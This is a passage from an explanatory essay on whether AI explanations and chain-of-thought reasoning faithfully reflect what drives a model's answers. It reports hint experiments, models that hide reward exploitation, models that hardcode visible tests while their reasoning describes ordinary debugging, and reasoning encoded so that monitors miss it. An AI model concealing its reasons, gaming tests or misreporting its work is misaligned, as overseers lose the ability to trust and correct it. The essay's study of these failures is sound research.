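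Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the first method into a rate. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and added one of six kinds of hint. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and information that the model was not supposed to have. The rate covers only the cases in which the hint succeeded:

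acknowledgement rate = responses that mention the hint's influence / responses whose answer the hint changed

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit flaws in the reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

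A low rate shows that the written reasoning is incomplete, but not that it is irrelevant. Suppose a chemistry student rules out two of four options and uses a professor's hint to choose between the other two. If the student writes down only the chemistry, the answer omits one cause but correctly reports another. A student who knows no chemistry and invents an argument for the professor's choice would be much closer to the violet node, which had no part in comparing the colours. Both students would get the same result on the hint test, because neither mentions the hint.

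Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted it better than size did. The rate was lowest for consistency hints (35.5%), which refer to an earlier answer, and for hints that give a professor's opinion (53.9%). The low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models.

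The figures depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints from a professor, the methods sometimes agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

They also depend on which text one reads. Reasoning models produce a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint suggested.

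| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgement rate, mentioned the hint only in its thinking in 92.5% of cases. A user who saw only its answers would almost never learn about the hint. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it, but a short answer leaves out most of a long train of thought, whatever the topic. The word search is also rough, because its list includes "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long discussion of a physics problem without referring to the hint.

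Whether a model's written reasoning mentions a factor doesn't settle whether that factor influenced its answer, so some researchers look inside the model instead. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on internal states from reasoning already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. On one of their two models, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 over five data sets, where guessing gives 0.5. A language model that judged the same reasoning from the text averaged about 0.575, only slightly better than guessing. The internal method was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

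### A written step that training teaches a model to ignore

Hint experiments test finished models, so they can't show when the answer came apart from the reasoning. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, followed this through training in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each training example was a chain such as

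2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 counts as 96. The first expression is the prompt, the second is the reasoning and the last number is the answer. The training loss covers the whole chain, including the written step, but zero loss does not show that the model uses that step to compute the answer. If every chain is correct, a model can compute the answer from the prompt, the written step or both, and the loss is zero in each case.

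To find out which of these a model had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed. It nearly always did when the training data had no errors. They think this is because training favors simple rules, and getting the answer from the written step takes one operation, while getting it from the prompt takes two. Training found the faithful solution even though the loss also allowed unfaithful ones.

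They then corrupted some of the training chains but left the final answers unchanged. In one experiment, they replaced a number in the prompt in 1% of chains, and the number in the written step in 10%. Computing the answer from the prompt was then right about 99% of the time, and computing it from the written step about 90%. The model first used the written step, then became uncertain whenever the step and the prompt disagreed, and finally computed the answer from the prompt and ignored the step. The loss fell throughout, so in this experiment lower loss went with less faithful reasoning. As with the doctor's stamp, the cause was that the feature people would like the model to use was the less accurate one.

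With 10% corruption in both places, the model remained in the middle stage. In another experiment, a longer expression in the prompt made the written step more useful, and models kept using it at higher levels of corruption. Wang and colleagues infer that prolonged training on written reasoning may make it less faithful. This is a large extrapolation from three-layer networks that write one line of reasoning, and they did not study reinforcement learning. Their experiments do show that the outcome depends not only on the loss but also on how reliable the written steps are and how much work they save.

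### Easy questions and hard ones

If written reasoning matters more when it saves more work, answers to hard questions should depend on it more. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue.

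| Questions | Usual accuracy | Error ignored, answer right | Error corrected in words, answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (subject knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The answers depended least on the written steps where the model made the fewest mistakes. On school arithmetic (GSM8K), it usually reached the right answer whatever the altered step contained. The distinction between ignoring an error and correcting it is unreliable, because it depends on how the language model that classifies the cases is instructed. Rewording those instructions changed the share of ignored errors among right answers from 4% to 89%, but didn't change the share of wrong answers. Human annotators found a smaller difference between the benchmarks. In a random sample,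 they blamed the planted error for a wrong answer in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. They did so in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases.

Jia and Mu at first changed numbers only in the GSM8K problems, so the kind of error might also have mattered. To check this, they made the same kind of change in the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and the share of wrong answers was 64.5%, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise, from about 12% to about 78%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained specifically for reasoning, was less easily misled. Its share of wrong answers was at most 16.8% on each of the three sets, although it was much less accurate than Gemma to begin with.

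These wrong answers probably don't all show reliance on reasoning. Within MMLU, the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts, where questions mostly test recall. A model that doesn't know a fact may accept a confident false statement about it. A model that notices a planted error and corrects it counts as resisting the text, even though it may be using its written steps carefully. Jia and Mu therefore claim to measure only how far the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

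In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own reasoning without planting errors in it. They stopped the model after each step, let it continue 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. They treated a step as important if it changed that proportion by more than 10 percentage points. In one response to a geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same: in both, the model suspected a mistake and proposed to check. The first did not change the proportion, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it exposed a sign error in the position of a point. Responses to problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, nearly always contained at least one important step, while responses to easier problems did so less often. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the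 text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

The measure can miss steps that the model needs. Suppose a model can do long multiplication only by writing out the steps, and always does so correctly. All 50 continuations from the very beginning then reach the right answer, so no step raises the proportion. Du and colleagues found that letting Qwen3-1.7B think at length raised, from 24% to 61%, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards. They conclude that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But a model that reliably solved them by writing out the steps would give the same result.

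### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

Long multiplication is a good example of why written reasoning might be more trustworthy than the hint experiments suggest. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so if a problem requires more, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. Du and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) and a 2025 report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for the view that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

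This view challenges the weakest part of the argument from risk, its comparison of all joint distributions of reasoning and answers, including many that no given model could produce. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems when it has to answer at once and 80% when it may write first. It cannot score 80% without using its writing, so its accuracy is evidence that the writing helps produce its answers.

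The hint experiments do not contradict this. A model can adopt a professor's answer with almost no computation, so it can do so without writing anything down. Because those experiments test written reasoning where a model needs it least, we can infer little from their low rates about a forty-step proof. We can also infer little about hints from such a proof, since a model might need every line of a calculation and still leave out the reason it chose that calculation over another.

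A model can also depend on written reasoning that readers can't understand. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so that the text carries information its apparent meaning doesn't convey. Showing that a model depends on its text does not rule out such encoding, just as the predictor's dependence on the violet node did not make that node a reason.

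Full faithfulness is not necessary for some purposes. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the reasoning can detect behaviour that matters, such as cheating on a test. According to Young, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning can be highly informative in this way without mirroring the model's computation. Similarly, a guard can learn of a prisoner's escape plan from a letter even if the letter gives false reasons for the plan. But monitoring fails if the relevant fact never appears in the reasoning, as Chen and colleagues found when models exploited flawed rewards. Jia and Mu also warn that the text may have little influence on the answer in easy tasks, and that in hard tasks a model may follow a wrong step to its conclusion before a monitor can intervene.

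### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

Since a reward for correct answers doesn't constrain the reasoning, developers could keep the reward and change what it strengthens. Jia, Benton and Easley, of Michigan State University and Anthropic, tried four ways to do this. One blocks the answer's direct access to the prompt while training computes the update to the model's weights. Another, CoT Gradient, lets only the words of the reasoning contribute directly to that update. The model still generates its responses as usual, and the same program scores them.

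In one experiment, Gemma 3 models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. With every training method, including ordinary training, the models learned to pass nearly all of these tests but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. Many of their programs were lookup tables that listed the expected output for each visible test. After ordinary training, the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the table and described routine debugging instead. With CoT Gradient, the table usually appeared in the reasoning before it appeared in the program. Two other methods also made the cheating more visible, but a fourth did not.

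The comparison closest to the argument from risk comes from Jia and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, using either ordinary training or CoT Gradient. The two versions were about equally accurate, and when the researchers later added wrong hints, both followed them at similar rates. Under ordinary training, the reasoning mentioned the hints the model had followed less and less often as training went on, which made it harder for a reader to tell that the model had been misled. With CoT Gradient, explicit mentions held steady.

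Some of the measures can overcount how often the reasoning mentions a hint. In an arithmetic experiment, the researchers counted a mention whenever the reasoning contained the hinted number, even if it appeared only as the final answer. They therefore also changed the hinted number, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, changing the number in the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient, changing it in the reasoning had at least roughly as large an effect as changing it in the prompt. All these models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and two of the four methods already required too much computation for the mathematics experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter model.

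## When low error does constrain the explanation

Low error is good evidence about an explanation in one simple case, where the designers choose the input features before the model receives any input. Suppose the predictor always gets the same set of features S and nothing else. Write x_S for the values of those features and η_S(x_S) for the probability that the label is 1 given those values. The predictor gives the same answer to all inputs that share x_S, so it errs on them with probability at least min(η_S(x_S), 1 − η_S(x_S)). Averaging over all inputs gives

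R(f) ≥ E[ min(η_S(X_S), 1 − η_S(X_S)) ] ≥ R*

The middle term is the Bayes risk given S. If a model's true risk is within two percentage points of R*, the Bayes risk given S must be too, so the features in S predict the label nearly as well as the whole input. Under log loss, the excess risk is at least the information about the label that the rest of the input would add.

The bound can also show that a model needs a particular feature, as it does for the doctor's stamp. In another invented example, three judges each vote yes or no by independent fair coin tosses, and the label is the majority verdict. Any one judge's vote matches the verdict 75% of the time. Knowing two judges' votes doesn't improve on that, because although the verdict is settled when they agree, they differ half the time, and the third judge's coin toss then decides it. Any predictor that works from a fixed set of votes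 and has an error below 25% must therefore receive all three.

Low error still does not show that the designers wanted the model to use S. For example, a model that receives only the technician's stamp reaches the Bayes risk of 10%. Low error also does not show that the model uses everything in S. If S contains both the lungs and the stamp, a model can ignore either one and still have an error of 10%.

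### When the selection depends on the input

The bound fails if an extractor reads the whole input before choosing S, because the choice then also carries information. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example in which the label is the sum of two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

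| The two features | What the extractor shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | The first feature, 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | The second feature, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | The second feature, 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | Nothing | 0 |

A predictor that learns these four cases is always right, although it receives only 0.75 features on average. With one fixed feature, it could be right only half the time.

Oosterhuis and colleagues call this leakage. They prove that a selector avoids it if and only if the probability of each selection depends on nothing except the values it shows:

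P(S | x) = P(S | x′) whenever x_S = x′_S

The example breaks this rule. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) have the same first feature, but the extractor shows that feature alone for (1, 1) and not for (1, 0). When the rule holds, knowing that the extractor chose S gives no information beyond the values in S. The bound then applies again, averaged over the selections, and low error shows that the displayed values were enough for most predictions.

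### Choosing features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues built a method called SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion) that follows this rule. It starts with no features. At each step it either stops or selects more features to reveal, using only the values already revealed. It cannot hide a feature again after revealing it, so a value that stays hidden has no influence on the selection.

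SUWR could reveal two of the three judges' votes, then reveal the third only if those two differ. It would always be right and would reveal 2.5 votes on average. In the chest-pain example, it would have to reveal troponin before using it to choose between the heart scan and the X-ray, so a doctor would learn that troponin had mattered.

The drawback is that the model must choose its first feature without using any of the input, so it either starts with the same feature for every patient or draws one at random with the same probabilities for every patient. If an explanation may contain only one feature, and every combination of feature values can occur, the choice of feature cannot depend on the input without leakage.

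Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on data with ten binary features in five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. They approximated the best trade-off between error and explanation size that is possible without leakage, and L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all beat it. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, which is impossible without leakage because being certain of the label requires knowing at least one feature from every pair. SUWR came close to the limit but did not exceed it.

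Avoiding leakage did not make SUWR less accurate on new data. On the artificial tasks where the sign of an eleventh feature decides which formula applies, SUWR selected that feature every time. Its AUC was 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896 on the three tasks, while the best results from other methods were 0.792, 0.791 and 0.877. Oosterhuis and colleagues think leakage gives a model more ways to overfit. If so, models with better explanations can sometimes have lower error on new cases, even though the true risk has no term for explanation quality.

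SUWR's guarantee covers which inputs the predictor receives, but not how it uses them. In a test on pictures of clothing, SUWR classified a bag correctly from four small patches, three on the edges of the bag and one empty. A reader can be sure that no other patch contributed, but still has to guess how the predictor used the empty one.

The guarantee also depends on how the designers define a feature. Many language models represent each word by numbers computed from the whole text. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that one word's representation may then contain information from any other word. Revealing a single word's representation could therefore reveal the answer.

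### A predictor that never learns the code

REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, trains its predictor on random subsets of the features so that the predictor cannot learn the extractor's code. This seems to be why REAL-X's accuracy on MNIST fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X.

As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which has the same penalty and optimisation procedure as REAL-X but trains the extractor and predictor together. BASE-X had an accuracy of 92.8%, but EVAL-X reached 56.9% on BASE-X's selections. The two radiologists who ranked L2X last on chest X-rays ranked REAL-X first, with an average rank of 1.08.

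The predictor in REAL-X and the evaluator learn the same task separately, so ideal versions would agree. The remaining seven-point gap must come from imperfect training, perhaps because the extractor adapted to errors specific to its own predictor. The 86.7% does not prove faithfulness either, since Hsia and colleagues constructed label-encoding explanations that EVAL-X does not detect.

Researchers disagree about whether REAL-X leaks. Ellinson and colleagues say that separate training prevents it, whereas Oosterhuis and colleagues count it among the methods that beat the limit in their test. The three judges suggest how both could be right:

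1. A predictor trained on random subsets learns that a single yes vote makes a yes verdict 75% likely.
2. The extractor reads all three votes and shows one that agrees with the majority.
3. The predictor follows the vote it receives, and is always right.

The extractor has selected evidence to fit a verdict it had already computed, which raises accuracy far above the 75% that one fixed vote allows, even though the predictor has not learned a code. EVAL-X would not detect this, because it would be just as accurate on the same votes. One warning sign is that the model is always right while its confidence stays at 75%.

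REAL-X's objective can even favour this selection. Showing one agreeing vote leaves a log loss of about 0.29, which a second agreeing vote would remove. If the penalty for each vote shown is between 0.29 and 0.41, showing the second vote adds more penalty than it removes in log loss, but showing one vote is still better than showing none.

In their method, Hide&Seek, Ellinson and colleagues replace hidden features with random values so that the predictor cannot tell which features are real. Their guarantee requires random values that fit the visible ones, as a real patient's other measurements would. In practice, they draw each value independently, which is easier. They found no leakage in their tests, even with highly correlated features.

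A selective extractor can still raise the predictor's accuracy under the ideal conditions. Suppose it keeps the first judge's vote if that vote matches the verdict, otherwise keeps the second judge's, and replaces the other two with random votes. A predictor that always repeats the first vote it receives is right 87.5% of the time (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5), although only one of the votes is real. The predictor cannot recognise the replaced votes, so the gain comes entirely from the extractor's choice of which vote to keep.

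### Penalising what the explanation leaves out

When an extractor selects only the first or last word of a review, nearly all the useful words remain outside the explanation. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this to detect the code. It adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The extractor pays a penalty of

max{ L_p − L_c + h, 0 }

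where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss and h is a margin. To avoid the penalty, the extractor has to select enough of the useful words that the complement predictor does clearly worse.

The researchers prove that a selection is optimal if it is sufficient for the label, leaves too little evidence outside it to predict the label, and stays within limits on length and number of phrases. It is optimal because each requirement, when met, brings a matching term in the objective to its minimum. They do not prove that such a selection exists for every data set, and there may be none if the evidence is spread over more words than the limit allows.

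They tested the idea on sentences about the appearance of beers, with an average of eight words selected. In the table, a "label-aware" extractor first predicts the label and then uses its prediction to choose words.

| Model | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Original design by Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original design with complement control | 82.9% | 73.2% |
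| Label-aware extractor | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-aware extractor with complement control | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The label-aware extractor without complement control was the most accurate model and left the most information outside its explanations. The words it left out were almost as useful for prediction as the full text, which gave a predictor 87.1% accuracy. Complement control removed much of that information and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.7 points. A predictor given only the left-out words was still 73.6% accurate, far above the 51.3% reached with no words.

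Complement control makes an explanation include the evidence in the input, whether or not the model used it. In the technician's hospital, the stamp is a copy of the lung feature. If the explanation leaves either out, the complement predictor can do as well as the predictor, so the extractor has to include both. The explanation for a model that relied only on the stamp would therefore also include the lungs, which might reassure a radiologist.

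### Training the stages separately

Joint training rewards an extractor and a predictor for developing a shared code. FRESH, a method by Jain and colleagues, removes that reward by training in separate stages. First, a model learns to classify full texts. A scoring method such as attention then rates how important each word is to that model, and a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words. Finally, a new classifier learns to predict the label from those words alone.

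The table shows F1 scores for the best version of each method. All three data sets are English texts. FRESH and the jointly trained design kept the same share of the words.

| Data (share of words kept) | Full text | FRESH | Jointly trained design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reports of medical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

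Jain and colleagues call FRESH "faithful by construction" because the final classifier receives only the selected words. The original design has the same guarantee and the same gap. The first model reads the whole text and has learned to predict the label, so its scores can depend on its prediction. If words that support the prediction score higher, the selection reveals that prediction, and the final classifier can learn the resulting pattern. Training the models separately removes the incentive to invent a code, but the extractor can still pick evidence to fit a prediction. Jain and colleagues say that their approach cannot readily explain why the extractor selected a particular passage.

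High accuracy from a short passage can also be weak evidence that the passage is special. The researchers showed people continuous passages from film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. People answered correctly about 92% of the time with FRESH's passages and about 84% of the time with passages chosen at random.

### An extractor that tries to mislead the predictor

A code fails if any extractor uses it to mislead the predictor. Wäldchen and colleagues use this in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), with characters borrowed from complexity theory. Merlin selects features to help Arthur, the predictor, find the right class, while Morgana selects features from the same input to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who made the selection, and he may decline to answer.

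In the coloured graphs, every graph contains a violet node. If Arthur answers "yes" whenever he receives one, Morgana can fool him by showing him the violet node of any "no" graph. Arthur therefore has to stop trusting violet nodes, and Merlin can no longer use them to signal "yes".

This also prevents the selective use of evidence that REAL-X allows. The judges split two to one in 75% of cases, and in those cases Morgana can show Arthur the minority vote, so he has to decline when he receives a single vote. Merlin can still convince him with two matching votes, because Morgana can never find two for the losing side.

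The main theorem concerns the precision of a feature, which is the probability that an input containing it belongs to the class for which Merlin showed it. Suppose Arthur is right about Merlin's features with probability at least 1 − ε_c in each class, and Morgana misleads him with probability at most ε_s in each class. The average precision of Merlin's features is then at least

1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

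Here B measures how unequal the classes are, and α measures how well Morgana finds misleading features compared with how well Merlin finds helpful ones. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, depends on how features cluster in the data.

With equal classes, an equally capable Morgana and both error rates at 5%, the guaranteed precision is 90% if κ is 1, 61% if κ is 10, and a useless 11% if κ is 100.

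To see why clustering matters, suppose each of 100 "yes" graphs contains a different rare symbol, while one of 100 "no" graphs contains all 100 symbols and the other 99 contain none. Each symbol appears once in each class, so seeing one doesn't help predict the label. But if Arthur answers "yes" whenever he is shown one of the symbols, Morgana can mislead him on only one "no" graph in 100. Arthur and Merlin can therefore use uninformative symbols and still make very few errors.

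Morgana's ability is the other weak point. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which applies the same game to named concepts, notes that searching exhaustively for her best selection is not feasible on high-dimensional data. If Morgana fails to mislead Arthur, she may simply have searched badly. Named concepts also bring back the problem of concepts with the wrong meaning, unless the designers check them against labels.

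Even a perfect score in this game shows only that Merlin's features are good evidence for the class. Merlin may have based his own classification on other features. For example, he could classify a review as negative because it mentions Iran, then show Arthur the word "disappointed".

### A lower bound that is only assumed

A general link between error and explanation would make these special designs less necessary. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, relies on such a link. Let f_E be a model guided by an explanation E, f* the best model available and E_S the ground-truth explanation. The claim is that

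R(f_E) − R(f*) ≥ ψ(d(E, E_S))

where d measures the distance between the two explanations, and ψ is an increasing function with ψ(0) = 0. If this were true, a model with almost no excess risk would need an almost correct explanation.

Li does not derive the inequality. It is Assumption 2 of the paper, and Li describes it as a weak converse of a theorem that runs the other way. That theorem gives an upper bound:

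R(f_E) − R(f*) ≤ 2B √(D/2)

Losses lie between 0 and B, and D measures how far the true data distribution is from the one the explanation implies. A further assumption is that D is small when the explanation is close to the truth. So a good explanation leads to low excess risk, but a bad one may too. The paper's next theorem, on the existence of explanations that are both accurate and useful, needs Assumption 2 to show that these explanations are close to the truth.

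Label encoding violates Assumption 2. The coloured-graph model has an excess risk of zero, so the inequality would require the violet node to be the ground-truth explanation, but the true explanation is the comparison of red and blue nodes. The assumption therefore excludes label encoding without any argument that it cannot happen. The assumption also fails in the technician's hospital, where "lungs" and "stamp" are different explanations with the same risk.

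Li's system could also violate it in another way. A language model receives the explanation together with the data, so it could ignore an irrelevant explanation and predict from the data alone, in which case low error would give no information about the explanation.

Li also uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data, so even a valid bound of this kind would not show that an explanation accurately describes what the model did.

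One experiment in the paper asked GPT-4o to predict artificial credit scores generated by a simple formula. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10% noise, and 0.81 with the true explanation. Better explanations led to better predictions, which supports the upper bound. The experiment does not test Assumption 2, because none of the prompts contained an irrelevant explanation or one that encoded the answer.

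The formula for the credit scores does suggest a case where one can prove a lower bound. Suppose the explanation is a list of weights w, the predictor simply applies those weights, and the features are uncorrelated. With a suitable constant term, the excess squared error is

Σ (w_j − w*_j)² Var(X_j)

where w* is the list of true weights. In Li's formula, each credit inquiry lowers the score by 15 points, and inquiries range evenly from 0 to 10. An explanation that put the effect at 14 points would add about 8.3 to the mean squared error. Every wrong weight has a cost, so low error does guarantee a nearly correct explanation.

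This works because the designers fix the rule in advance and the explanation is the whole rule. It also depends on the features varying separately. If one feature were a copy of another, as with the technician's stamp, moving weight from one to the other would not increase the error.

### Explanations that anyone can check

Some explanations are convincing no matter who produced them. If a program classifies 8,051 as not prime and gives 83 × 97 as its reason, anyone can check the multiplication. Formal proofs can be checked in the same way, on a larger scale. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, and it needs no information about the proof's author.

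Label encoding cannot pass such a check, because the word "yes" alone proves nothing, even if the author writes it only when the answer is yes. In the Merlin-Arthur game, Morgana could never succeed against a sound checker, since it accepts no proof of a false statement. Two matching votes from the three judges are a small proof of this kind, because they settle the verdict however the third judge voted.

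But the proof shows only that the answer is correct, not how the program found it. The program may have tried every possible divisor of 8,051, remembered the factors from its training data, or guessed. Likewise, the same two votes would convince Arthur whether Merlin had counted all three or stopped after two. How the program found the answer matters for predicting what it will do next. If it remembered the factors of 8,051, it may fail on the next number, and nobody could tell that from its correct proof.

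Many questions also have no proof that a checker could test. "Prime number" has an exact definition, but no formal rule derives a diagnosis of pneumonia from the pixels of an X-ray. Even when a proof exists, it may be long. To prove that a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, a model could pair each red node with a different blue node and show that a blue one is left over. The reader would still need the whole graph to check that the model had included every red node.
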